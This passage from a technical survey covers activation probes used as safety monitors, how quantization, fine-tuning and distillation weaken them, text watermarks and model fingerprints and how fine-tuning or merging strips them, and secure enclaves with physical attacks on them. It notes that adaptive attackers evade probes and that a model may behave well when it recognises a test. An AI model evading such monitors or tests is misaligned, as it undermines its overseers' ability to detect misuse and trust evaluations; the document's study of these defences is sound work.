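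A likely reason is that quantization methods are designed to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning is meant to change it. Duan's study fine-tuned with low-rank adapters, and it made almost no difference whether the adapter stayed separate or was merged into the main weights. An adapter on Taalas's HC1 chip could therefore make a probe unreliable even though the base weights are in read-only memory.

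The information that a probe needs usually survives fine-tuning. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. Another repair doesn't even need labels. Operators run the same prompts through the old and new models, fit a map from the new activations to the old ones, and apply the old probe to the mapped activations. In a further test, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. But operators first have to notice that the old probe performs worse, which is easy to miss because it still produces scores.

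In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (October 2026), Bakker and Louizos confirmed the pattern and tested a more robust kind of probe. Their ordinary probes distinguished unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound alarming. They then quantized the models or fine-tuned them on 256 or 512 examples to refuse harmful requests. The table shows the average change in AUC, in points.

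| Model | Change | Ordinary probes | Anchored probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8-bit quantization | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4-bit quantization | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Refusal fine-tuning | −4.8 to −8.1 | −0.1 to −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8-bit quantization | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4-bit quantization | −3.6 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Refusal fine-tuning | −8.0 to −9.8 | −3.3 to −4.2 |

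Quantization barely affected the larger model's probes but did more damage to the smaller model's, mainly at one of the six layers tested. Operators should recheck probes after quantization too, especially at lower precision than this study used, such as the HC1's mix of 3-bit and 6-bit weights.

An anchored probe does not read activations directly. It compares each prompt with a fixed set of example prompts, the anchors a₁ to a_k, and reads the angles between their activations:

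R(x) = [angle(g(x), g(a₁)), …, angle(g(x), g(a_k))],

where g(x) joins the activations from several layers into one long list. This is like describing a place by its relation to known landmarks instead of by its coordinates on one particular map. With 300 anchors, the probe always reads 300 numbers, however large the model is.

Combining several layers probably contributes more to the anchored probes' stability than the anchors themselves do. Anchored probes that used only one layer lost more AUC than ordinary probes on the fine-tuned 7B model. Bakker and Louizos also tried recomputing the anchors' activations in the fine-tuned model, but this did not reliably improve the results. It should have helped if the probes were stable because fine-tuning rotates all the activations together and leaves the angles between them unchanged.

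The two studies reached different results on how fragile this kind of probe is. Duan used the same set of prompts for one of four monitors, and that monitor was the most stable, with large drops in at most about 12% of fine-tuned cases. The least stable monitor detected personal information. The studies used different fine-tuning data, which could explain the difference in results. This difference suggests that operators should measure the effect of each update themselves.

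### Why a probe still works after its direction rotates

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, October 2026) found that distillation did little damage to probes, even though it can involve much more training than the small updates in those studies. The study trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models built from the same base. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by training the base on text from its larger model R1.

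Tsatsos also measured each model's "safety direction", the direction in activation space from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. It had rotated by 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models and by 31 to 35 degrees in the distilled ones. Yet the probes' AUC changed by only −1.1 to +2.7 points across all the models, and by −1.1 to +1.0 points in the distilled ones.

Geometry explains most of this. Suppose w points along the base model's safety direction and the new model's safety direction is at an angle θ to it. The probe measures only the part of the difference between safe and unsafe prompts that lies along w, which is cos θ times the full difference. For a rotation of 30 degrees, cos θ is 0.87, so the probe keeps 87% of the separation between the two groups, and it would lose all of it only at 90 degrees.

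The effect on AUC is smaller still. If the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, with their centres d standard deviations apart, then the AUC, as a fraction, is

AUC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe trained directly on the distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 93.0. The safety direction in that model had rotated by 35 degrees, which should reduce d to 82% of its value and the AUC to about 88.6. The transferred probe scored 89.7.

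In the distilled models, the probes kept between 88% and 98% of the separation, generally more than the formula predicts. Part of the rotation may have been in directions that the probes ignore, although four models are too few to be sure. Safe and unsafe prompts were also slightly easier to tell apart in the new models than in the old ones, which offset some of the loss.

The rotation also doesn't seem specific to safety. Tsatsos measured 38 other directions, based on properties such as prompt length, and distillation rotated them by similar amounts. A large rotation is therefore not good evidence that a probe has failed, and it is better to test the probe itself.

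AUC depends only on how prompts rank against each other. If every score rose by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same, but more prompts would cross the threshold. Something similar may have happened in the distilled models. On a second set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming requests in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. An operator who keeps a probe after distillation may therefore have to adjust b even if the AUC is stable.

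These false alarms also suggest that the probes partly detect alarming words. To prevent this, the main test pairs harmless requests such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with harmful ones that use the same words. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 15 to 20 points on that test, but by only 3 to 20 points on the second set, which pairs prompts less carefully. Some of what survives distillation may be the ability to recognise alarming words, which is easier to preserve than an understanding of harm.

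### Probes rarely carry over between base models

In Tsatsos's study, probes transferred to the finished student from the model it started as, but not from its teacher. So a company that distils its large model into a small one with a different base cannot expect the large model's probes to work on the small one.

An ordinary probe trained on one model cannot be applied to another that has a different number of activations per layer. Even when the numbers match, the activations may not mean the same things. Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same width and depth, and the probes performed at chance in the main tests. Tsatsos cites earlier work at Anthropic on models deliberately trained to misbehave after a trigger. In that work, directions for detecting the trigger carried over between models with the same base but not between models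 with different bases.

Anchored probes transfer better between models because every model can process the same anchors. In Bakker and Louizos's tests on six models, probes for unsafe replies averaged AUCs of 86.4 and 83.6 on two datasets after being moved to a new model, compared with 94.9 and 87.5 on the model they were trained on. Results on models from other families were mixed. On one of the datasets, the AUC was 79.2 for OLMo 3 7B but only 57.5 for gpt-oss-20b, though these figures are uncertain because the newer models gave few unsafe replies.

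Another transferred probe, which predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem, performed close to chance on gpt-oss-20b, with an AUC of 52.4. A probe trained on gpt-oss-20b reached 78.7, so the model's activations contained the information. An operator would still need some labelled examples from the new model to check a transferred probe before relying on it.

### Reading harm in a model that no longer refuses

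Quantization seems to affect refusals and probes differently. Some of Kadadekar's 4-bit models lost most of their refusals while their internal refusal direction hardly changed, and Duan's probes for harmful prompts mostly kept working after quantization. A probe could therefore still detect harmful requests in a quantized model that has started to fulfil them. This inference is plausible because a model can detect a harmful request without refusing it, but none of these studies measured both refusals and probe performance in the same quantized copy.

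A probe is therefore a useful backup for a compressed model, because the operator can use it to block a request that the model would have answered. But a working probe is not evidence that the model still refuses. Conversely, Bakker and Louizos made the ordinary probes worse by fine-tuning their models specifically to refuse harmful requests, which presumably made refusals more reliable.

### Activation monitors in production

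*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google runs probes on versions of Gemini that the public uses, to detect misuse. The published experiments cover requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes classified these requests about as accurately as Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a language model. The probe classifies the clear cases, and the language model classifies requests whose probe scores fall between two thresholds. When the probe sent 8% of requests to the language model, the combination made fewer errors than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide.

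Existing probes worked poorly on long inputs. A simple probe averages its scores over all the tokens, so a short harmful passage can have little effect on the average for a long document. If 10 tokens score 5 and another 9,990 score −1, the average is about −0.99 and the probe does not flag the document. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that use the highest-scoring token or short passage instead. But their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor, so these probes cannot be the only defence.

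Khatri lists Anthropic's activation probes, along with Google's, among the misuse monitors now in production. Anthropic serves Claude on three families of chips, so it would need a working hook in the software for each family. A fault like those of August and September 2025 could affect a monitor on only one family.

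## Watermarks and model fingerprints

Monitors work while a model is running. Watermarks and fingerprints help people recognise a model's text, or a copy of the model itself, after it has left the developer's hands. A watermark can show that a passage probably came from a particular AI system. A fingerprint can show that an unfamiliar model is a copy of a known one, so that earlier findings about the original may apply to it. People use the word "watermark" for three different things:

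| Kind of mark | Where it is | What it identifies | Does it survive if someone else runs the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler watermark | The serving software | Text | Only if they use the same watermarking code |
| Watermark in the weights | The weights | Text | Yes, until changes to the weights weaken it |
| Model fingerprint | The weights and the behaviour they produce | The model | Usually, depending on what they change |

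Researchers use "watermark" and "fingerprint" inconsistently. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, point out that one paper calls a secret trigger with a set reply an "instructional fingerprint" and another calls it a "backdoor watermark". They reserve "fingerprint" for features that a model has without anyone inserting them. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, also include marks that a developer inserts to identify the model. The wider definition is more convenient here because it classifies a mark by what it identifies.

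### How a sampler watermark works

Liu, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks*, describe a common method, which takes four steps for each token:

1. The software combines a secret key with the preceding tokens to produce a number that looks random.
2. It uses this number to split the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
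3. It adds a fixed amount δ to the logit of every green token.
4. The sampler converts the logits into probabilities and draws a token as usual.

Suppose γ is 0.25, δ is 2.3 and four tokens are equally likely, one of them green. The watermark raises the green token's probability from 25% to 77%. But if a red token has a probability of 99% and a green one has 1%, the green token's probability rises only to about 9%. The watermark therefore has most effect when several tokens are likely.

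The detector needs the text and the key but not the model. It recreates the green list for each position and counts the green tokens. If g of the T tokens are green, the score is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number in unmarked text. If 90 of 200 tokens are green and γ is 0.25, chance would produce about 50, so

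z = (90 − 50) / √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 6.5.

An unmarked text would contain that many green tokens less than once in a billion tries, assuming that each token is an independent draw.

Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts. With the same 45% share of green tokens, a 50-token text scores only 3.3. Liu, Cong and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which a text with that share would reach at about 75 tokens. Under the usual bell-curve approximation, that threshold wrongly flags about one unmarked text in 30,000.

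### Watermarks in use in 2026

The EU's AI Act led several large developers to watermark text in 2026. The Act's rules on marking AI-generated content took effect on 2 August, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft had agreed to follow the related code of practice, according to a report by ACS, Australia's professional body for computing. Google already used its SynthID watermark on most of its AI-generated text.

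Anthropic announced in August that Claude would use a version of SynthID. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that this method changes how the sampler chooses between suitable words, without favouring a list of words. If "overcast" and "grey" would both fit a sentence, an ordinary sampler chooses between them with a random number, while Claude's calculates the choice from the key and the few preceding words. Readers see no pattern, but someone with the key can check whether the words match the choices the sampler would have made.

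Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region. OpenAI, which already watermarked audio with SynthID, has started more narrowly, announcing on 5 October that it was extending watermarking to text in the EU (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). Sharma (2026), in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*, reported that the watermark would reach ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex over the following weeks. Developers using OpenAI's API can opt in, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*.

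None of these watermarks is conclusive. Southern reports that OpenAI's tests show editing can weaken its mark. Factual passages and code carry less of Claude's watermark because they leave fewer choices for the next word. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", for example, only "Mathematica" is right. Detecting the mark also doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited or translated it. If the detector finds nothing, the text could still come from Claude, or from another company's model that uses a different key.

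### The chip and the sampler

A sampler watermark does not depend on the chip. The software calculates the green list from the key and the token IDs, which are whole numbers, so rounding does not affect the list. Rounding on another chip can still change the reply, but the sampler watermarks the new reply too, and the detector does not compare the two. For the same reason, a company can quantize the model it serves and keep the watermark.

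Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* is consistent with this. It lists the watermark as present when customers use supported models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, although it does not compare chips. The code that selects tokens still has to work on every platform. The compiler bug that affected Claude in August 2025 was in this step, and a similar bug could weaken the watermark on one family of chips but not the others.

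Watermarking depends on the sampler's settings. Anthropic warns that six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not reliably carry the watermark when a customer changes the temperature or limits which tokens the sampler considers. A method that only replaces the source of randomness cannot watermark text at a temperature of zero, because the sampler makes no random choices.

Anyone who has a model's weights, whether stolen or openly released, can run them with an ordinary sampler that adds no watermark, just as the clerks could leave out the watermarking rule. The watermarks that companies introduced in 2026 therefore cover only text from systems that run their watermarking code.

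### Training a watermark into the weights

Developers can make open-weight copies carry a watermark by training the model to imitate its own watermarked output. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, describe the most widely used training method, watermark distillation. The teacher is the original model with a watermarking sampler, and the student starts as a copy of the same model without one. Training reduces

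L(θ) = E[Σ_t KL(w(p₀) ‖ p_θ)],

where p₀ is the original model's probabilities for the token at position t, w is the watermarking step that favours green tokens, and p_θ is the student's probabilities. KL is the same measure of difference as in ordinary distillation. After training, the model itself favours green tokens, so text from an ordinary sampler contains too many of them and the usual detector works.

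In the study's main set-up, the green list depends only on the preceding token, so the student has to learn which quarter of the vocabulary is green after each token. Training Llama 3.1 8B to do this took about four hours on four GPUs. Scharff and colleagues set their detector so that it would wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, which is much more lenient than a threshold of 4. The detector caught all the English passages from a watermarking sampler and 98.7% of those from the watermarked weights.

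Other methods edit the weights directly. GaussMark, for example, adds small changes that depend on a secret key and needs no training.

### Quantization, fine-tuning and merging

Users routinely modify open-weight models, so a watermark in the weights is useful only if it survives common modifications. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović et al., 2025) called this property durability and found that existing methods lacked it.

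Quantization does the least damage to watermarks. *OpenStamp* (2026), which presents another way to watermark weights, reports that the watermarks from its method and the alternatives it tested all remained easy to detect after 8-bit and 4-bit quantization. Although 4-bit rounding can undo unlearning, watermarks probably survive it because the detector adds up evidence from hundreds of tokens and can tolerate some loss. If rounding reduced the share of green tokens from 45% to 38%, a text of 200 tokens would still score about 4.2.

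Fine-tuning damages watermarks much more, even when the user isn't trying to remove them. Scharff and colleagues fine-tuned watermarked models on subjects such as mathematics and German. Detection fell from about 98% to 15–25% on the fine-tuned subject and 28–40% on other subjects. *OpenStamp* reports a similar pattern after training on instructions, with watermarks that can stay strong in general text but weaken in replies to instructions. A test on general text could therefore miss the loss in those replies, which matter most to users.

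Merging combines the weights of two or more models without further training. In its simplest form, the new weights are

θ_M = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀,

where θ and θ₀ are the two models' weights and α sets the proportions. People use it to combine skills, or to recover abilities that a model lost during fine-tuning, and they have shared over 40,000 merged models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If θ has a watermark and θ₀ is the same model without one, an equal merge halves every change that the watermark made to the weights. GaussMark's detection rate fell from about 89% to 34% after an equal merge of this kind.

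To help watermarks survive merging, Scharff and colleagues simulate merging during training. At each step, they temporarily mix the student with the unwatermarked original in random proportions and train the mixture to match the watermarked teacher. Tamper-resistant training similarly simulates fine-tuning. Compared with ordinary watermark distillation, the method of Scharff and colleagues raised detection after merging by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51, but took about three times as many GPU-hours.

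With this method, a merge of two fine-tuned copies was also easier to detect than either copy alone, which was not the case after ordinary watermark distillation. Averaging probably helps because it keeps what the copies share, including the watermark, and halves what each round of fine-tuning changed.

These results come from the method's developers and cover models with three and eight billion parameters. The method does not solve the fine-tuning problem, and someone who wants to remove a watermark from open weights usually can. Finding the watermark is still good evidence of where a text came from, but failing to find it is very weak evidence that the text came from elsewhere.

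### Model fingerprints

A trigger-based fingerprint is a secret question with a set answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt2Fingerprint*, define it as a change to the weights after which

f(x) = y* if x = x*, and the original model's reply otherwise,

where x* is the trigger and y* is the answer. The owner can send the trigger to a public service and see whether the answer comes back, without access to the weights.

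A separate fingerprint for each customer could also show who leaked a copy. Xu and colleagues describe a case from January 2024 in which an anonymous user uploaded a large model to Hugging Face. The head of the French company Mistral later confirmed that it was one of the company's internal models, which had leaked through a business partner.

Other fingerprints are features a model already has, such as patterns in its weights or in its replies to certain questions. They need no preparation, so people can use them on models that are already public. Chen and colleagues consider them weaker proof of ownership because anyone with access to a model can extract its fingerprint and claim the model as their own. That objection matters less to a safety tester, who mainly wants to know which model a service is running or which model someone has modified.

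Developers can also insert a fingerprint into a model's internal processing. *SEAL* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts with facts the model already knows, such as that Paris is the capital of France. It adjusts the weights so that the activations for "Paris" point towards one of two secret directions, which stand for 0 and 1, without changing the model's answer. With 64 such facts, the model carries a 64-bit code. An owner who has the weights of a suspected copy can read the code from the copy's activations. Without the weights, the owner has to estimate the code from small shifts in the logits, which some services make available.

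### How well fingerprints survive

Dai and colleagues tested codes of different lengths after fine-tuning, quantization, merging and a form of distillation. About 1% of the bits were wrong on average, and the worst result was 4.1%, after merging. Quantization caused errors in at most 0.39% of bits.

Dai and colleagues recommend claiming ownership only if every bit matches, but if each bit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, all 64 are right only about 53% of the time (0.99⁶⁴). Allowing up to four errors would work much better and add almost no risk of a false match, because the chance that a random 64-bit code differs from the owner's in at most four places is about one in 27 trillion. Dai and colleagues also suggest error-correcting codes, which work much like those that protect memory.

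The tests were also fairly mild. They used only 8-bit quantization, and the merges combined the marked model with a fine-tuned version of itself, giving the marked model 70% of the weight. In the distillation test, the fingerprinted model was the student and learned from another teacher, so the test does not show whether a fingerprint passes from a marked teacher to a new student. Passing it on would be difficult because the new student has different weights and might never see the secret inputs.

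*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) combines triggers with internal signals. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, and components called routers choose which ones. Secret triggers make the routers choose particular experts, and these choices form a code. The standard code has 16 positions with four possible values each, enough to give about 4.3 billion copies different codes.

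In their tests, Liu, Shin and Wang recovered at least 98% of the positions after ordinary fine-tuning and at least 96.9% after quantizing the routers to 8 or 4 bits. When they quantized the attention weights to 4 bits and read the code only from the model's outputs, they recovered at least 84.4%. If up to five of 10,000 licensees merged their copies by averaging them, an owner who had the merged weights could identify every participant.

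Many of these robustness figures come from the methods' own designers, who often report much worse results for competing methods. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, existing trigger-based fingerprints did little better than chance at recognising modified copies. Three methods that read features already present in the weights or activations did almost as well as SEAL, although Liu, Wang and colleagues' survey describes weight-based fingerprints as typically weak after merging or distillation.

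Results for WoE, a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, can depend heavily on the test. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), which introduced the watermark, reports detection rates of about 80% even in the harder case where another model has learned from the watermarked one. In Liu, Shin and Wang's comparison, WoE succeeded only 18.5% of the time on average, ranging from 0% on Gemma 4 to 94.5% on OLMoE. The two papers use different tests, so their figures don't directly contradict each other. Because results also varied so much between models, a developer should test a fingerprint on the model that will carry it.

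### Traces in a student's text

A sampler watermark can carry over to a model that another developer trains on the watermarked text, even if that model doesn't use the sampler. The text contains unusually many green tokens, and the student model learns to favour them. Researchers call such a watermark radioactive. Watermark distillation works the same way, except that here the student's developer may not know the text is watermarked.

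The trace is weaker than the original signal. In Liu, Cong and colleagues' experiments, the z-score fell from about 20 in the teacher's text to about 6 in the student's, still above their detection threshold of 4. If the texts were equally long, the student's text had about 30% of the teacher's excess of green tokens.

A trace of the WoE watermark can pass to a student model with a different architecture. In its developers' test, a watermarked mixture-of-experts model wrote 40,000 passages of 512 tokens, and Llama 3 8B, which has no experts, was then fine-tuned on them. The detector flagged 79.2% of the student's texts when the teacher was OLMoE and 81.1% when it was a DeepSeek model. For control students, whose teachers had no watermark, it flagged only 1.4% and 1.3%. In a sample of 20 texts, the detector would therefore be expected to flag about 16 if the student had learned from the watermarked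 teacher, and usually none if it had not.

Hidden preferences, such as a liking for owls, usually pass only weakly between different base models. A watermark probably passes more easily because its pattern is in the text and does not depend on side effects specific to one model's weights.

A teacher may leave a trace in a student without writing any text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the teacher only scored the student's answers, but the student still acquired a detectable pattern in the form of its answers and in how it solved problems. The trace remained detectable after continued training, although targeted attempts to remove it weakened it further.

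### Traces as evidence of unauthorised distillation

To find a trace, the owner needs the watermark's key and some access to the student. *TextSeal* (2026) used a test that feeds the student the teacher's original text and records the student's most likely token at each position. This is easiest if the student's weights are public. The test checks whether these tokens match the watermark more often than expected by chance. It must exclude tokens that appear earlier in the passage, because the student may be copying them.

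If the student is available only as a service, the owner has to look for the pattern in text that it generates. *Watermark Basins* (2026) proposes a new way to do this and identifies only one earlier method, which counts favoured tokens in the student's text.

Watermarking a teacher model's text does not make it less useful for training a copy. In *TextSeal*, student models gained 10 to 15 percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems, with no significant difference between those trained on watermarked text and those trained on ordinary text. A watermark can help an owner detect distillation afterwards, but it does not prevent it.

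In controlled experiments, researchers have used traces to distinguish students of watermarked teachers from other students fairly reliably. But those experiments used mostly small students and research watermarks, and the researchers knew what each student had learned from. In a real dispute, the watermarked text might be a small part of the training data, which would weaken the trace. The method also works only if the teacher's text was watermarked when the other company collected it. Anthropic made its accusations against three Chinese companies in February 2026, six months before it announced Claude's watermark, so the watermark cannot help settle them.

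A clear trace of Claude's watermark in another developer's model could show that the model had learned from Claude's text, but not how the developer got that text. People publish AI-written text online, so the developer could have picked up the trace by training on ordinary web pages. The watermark also contains nothing that identifies a user or an account, so Anthropic would need other evidence, such as account records, to show that the developer had collected the text in breach of Anthropic's terms. Other people would also have reason to doubt a test that only Anthropic can run, so a convincing case would probably require Anthropic to let an independent examiner use the key.

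## Secure enclaves, weight protection and checks on what is running

Watermarks and fingerprints help people recognise a model after a copy has left its developer's control. Secure enclaves are meant to stop the weights from leaving in a usable form, and they also let customers check which software a remote computer is running. Customers can do some of this checking without special hardware by recomputing some of the model's replies on a machine they trust.

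### Secrecy, integrity and attestation

Encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt data before working on it. At that point, whoever runs the machine can read that data, including a model's weights. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes an enclave as separating three roles, with the cloud company running the chip, the manufacturer securing it, and the customer controlling the data.

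Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, list three promises that an enclave makes:

- Secrecy means that the hardware encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the machine's operating system never has.
- Integrity means that the hardware detects tampering with that memory.
- Attestation means that the hardware signs a record of the software it loaded, which someone elsewhere can check before trusting the machine.

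Current server enclaves only partly protect integrity. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reports that memory encryption on Intel and AMD servers does not guarantee freshness, so the processor cannot verify that it is reading the latest data.

Enclaves also do not guarantee that the machine will keep running. The operator can still switch it off, which is useful if the model inside is misbehaving.

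### From start-up to the key that unlocks the weights

Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Much of the design is secret. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it from patents and by intercepting the messages between Nvidia's software and the chip. The GPU relies on an Intel or AMD processor that has an enclave of its own. In outline, a session that protects a model's weights goes like this:

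1. The CPU creates a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory it encrypts with a temporary key. It also records a measurement of the software that the virtual machine loads.
2. The GPU restarts in confidential mode. A small security processor starts first and launches the GPU's control software only if Nvidia's signature on it is valid.
3. The GPU and its driver in the virtual machine agree on a shared secret, from which they derive keys for the commands and data that pass between them.
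4. The GPU sets up a protected region of memory and a firewall that keeps the host out.
5. The GPU signs an attestation report. Its signing key traces back to an identity key that Nvidia burned into the chip during manufacture. The CPU signs a similar report about the virtual machine.
6. The owner of the weights checks both signatures and compares the measurements with the expected values.
7. If everything matches, the owner sends the virtual machine the key that decrypts the weights. The virtual machine decrypts them and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted link.

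A measurement is a hash, a short number computed from a file in such a way that changing even one bit of the file gives a different number. Systems often combine the hashes of several components by computing

m′ = H(m, H(c)),

where H is the hash function, m is the measurement so far and c is the next component. The final value then depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded. The owner also sends a fresh random number for the hardware to sign along with the measurement, so nobody can reuse an old report.

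The key for the weights has to come from outside the enclave because the enclave's memory key disappears when the machine restarts. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that large services constantly start and stop machines that may all need the same long-lived secret. A separate server can hold that secret and release it only to machines that pass attestation.

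The measurement in step 1 covers the software but not the weights, which are loaded later as data. To tie a particular model to the report, the developer can include the hash of the correct weights in the measured software and have that software reject weights that don't match.

### What confidential mode costs

The table compares measurements on two generations of Nvidia GPUs. The Hopper speeds come from *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), and the Blackwell figures come from Asad and Grunseid.

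| | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200) |
|---|---|---|
| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Links between GPUs | Not tested | Encrypted |
| Throughput lost when running models | 4–8% | 1–3% if well configured, 30–40% with some standard software |
| Throughput lost in training | Not measured | 10–13% |

Gu and colleagues used an H100 server with eight GPUs, but its confidential mode did not support using several of them together, which is a serious limitation for models too large for one GPU. Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 229 billion parameters in confidential mode on Blackwell GPUs and lost about 1.5% of throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight.

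These figures do not show exactly how much Blackwell improved on Hopper, because the two studies used different models and software. Asad and Grunseid also work for a company that sells confidential computing. But their comparison was well controlled, since they ran each model on the same machine with confidential mode on and off.

Most of the slowdown comes from communication, not calculation. Encrypting each command the CPU sends to start a kernel on the GPU adds about 12 millionths of a second. In one test, producing a token took about 181 such commands, and confidential mode raised the time for that step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. With the whole sequence recorded in advance and launched by a single command, the time rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds. Training slows down more because the GPUs exchange large amounts of data, all of which the hardware has to encrypt.

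Gu and colleagues write that a GPU must hold the weights unencrypted in its memory to use them, which is probably accurate, at least for Hopper. Access controls protect the weights there, along with the difficulty of probing memory inside the chip's package. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted even in GPU memory, but their paper's list of encrypted links does not include it.

Confidential mode can also affect a model's behaviour slightly. On Blackwell, it blocks a feature that some kernels use to combine results from several GPUs, so the software switches to other kernels. These may add numbers in a different order, which could occasionally change a token in the output. Nvidia also disables detailed profiling in this mode to keep protected data from leaking. This may make it harder for engineers to trace faults like those that affected Claude in 2025.

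Homomorphic encryption would avoid trusting the chip, because it lets a computer calculate with data that stay encrypted. However, Chrapek and colleagues report that it can be up to 10,000 times slower, and it does not show that the computer did the right calculation.

### What attestation proves

A valid attestation report shows that a genuine device loaded particular software. The report relies on a secret key in the hardware, because an emulator could copy everything else. If the software checks the weights, the report also shows which model is running.

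None of this makes the model safe, because an enclave will run a model that helps with cyberattacks just as it will run one that refuses. The measured software can also contain bugs, and the more software an enclave includes, the more the customer has to trust. Intel offers one kind of enclave for single applications and another, called TDX, for whole virtual machines. Chrapek and colleagues found TDX much easier to use, but its customers have to trust an entire operating system.

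Attestation does not necessarily show a customer which machine they are talking to. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could divert a connection to a compromised machine after the customer had verified a genuine one. The weakness affected real services, including the system that processes some WhatsApp messages for Meta.

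Enclaves also complicate monitoring. If the company that runs the servers cannot read the conversations, it cannot check them for misuse. The monitor has to run inside the enclave instead, and the developer has to decide what the monitor may report to people outside. However, attestation could give outsiders evidence that the monitor is there, whereas they normally have to rely on the operator's claim.

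### Signing a model's test results

Researchers have proposed extending attestation to facts about the model itself, such as its score on a safety test. An enclave would load the weights and the test, run the test, and sign a statement such as

Sign(H(weights), H(test), score).

The developer would not have to show the tester the weights, and the tester could keep the questions secret from the developer. A customer could later compare the hash of the weights in this statement with the one in the service's attestation report. If they matched, the service would be using the tested weights.

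The hash would change if anyone changed the weights, so the signed score for a 16-bit model would not apply to a 4-bit copy. This is useful because rounding weights to 4 bits sometimes removes refusals. But the hash does not cover the sampler, the system prompt or the number format used for the calculations, so the statement would have to include these separately.

Signing the result also does not make a poor test informative. A model may behave well because it recognises it is being tested, or misbehave too rarely for the test to catch. Attested results would therefore mainly guard against a developer misreporting a score or serving a different model from the one it tested.

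### Attackers with physical access

In October 2025, researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that could defeat current Intel and AMD enclaves and, through them, Nvidia's attestation, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. They said the attack takes physical access to a server and equipment costing under $1,000.

Both manufacturers replied that such attacks are outside their threat model, the list of attacks a product is meant to withstand. Intel left its earlier position unchanged in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix. Schneier objects that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against.

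Whether this objection succeeds depends on who has the machine. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEE.fail* that manufacturers design server enclaves for data centres and rely on the operator to keep them physically secure. But many customers use enclaves because they do not want to trust the operator. If a developer runs its own guarded data centre, enclaves still protect it from hackers who take over a server remotely. They offer much less protection when the developer sends encrypted weights to a customer's building, because the customer can open the server.

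The manufacturers' position has changed little since then. In December 2025, AMD released fixes for a different flaw that requires physical access to exploit, but AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* still describes the flaw as outside the threat model. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a software update cannot change how its existing processors encrypt memory. In September 2026, De Meulemeester and colleagues defeated Intel and AMD enclaves again, this time with a device that costs $159 to build.

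Some recent weaknesses can be exploited with software alone. In 2026, Tom's Hardware reported one that let a malicious cloud company read protected memory and forge attestation reports on AMD systems. The manufacturers' argument about physical attacks does not apply to such cases.

Some customers now check where a machine is as well as what it is running. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adding ways to verify that a processor is in a known data centre, or accepting only processors on an approved list. This helps, but customers must again trust the data centre's staff.

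### Security levels for weights

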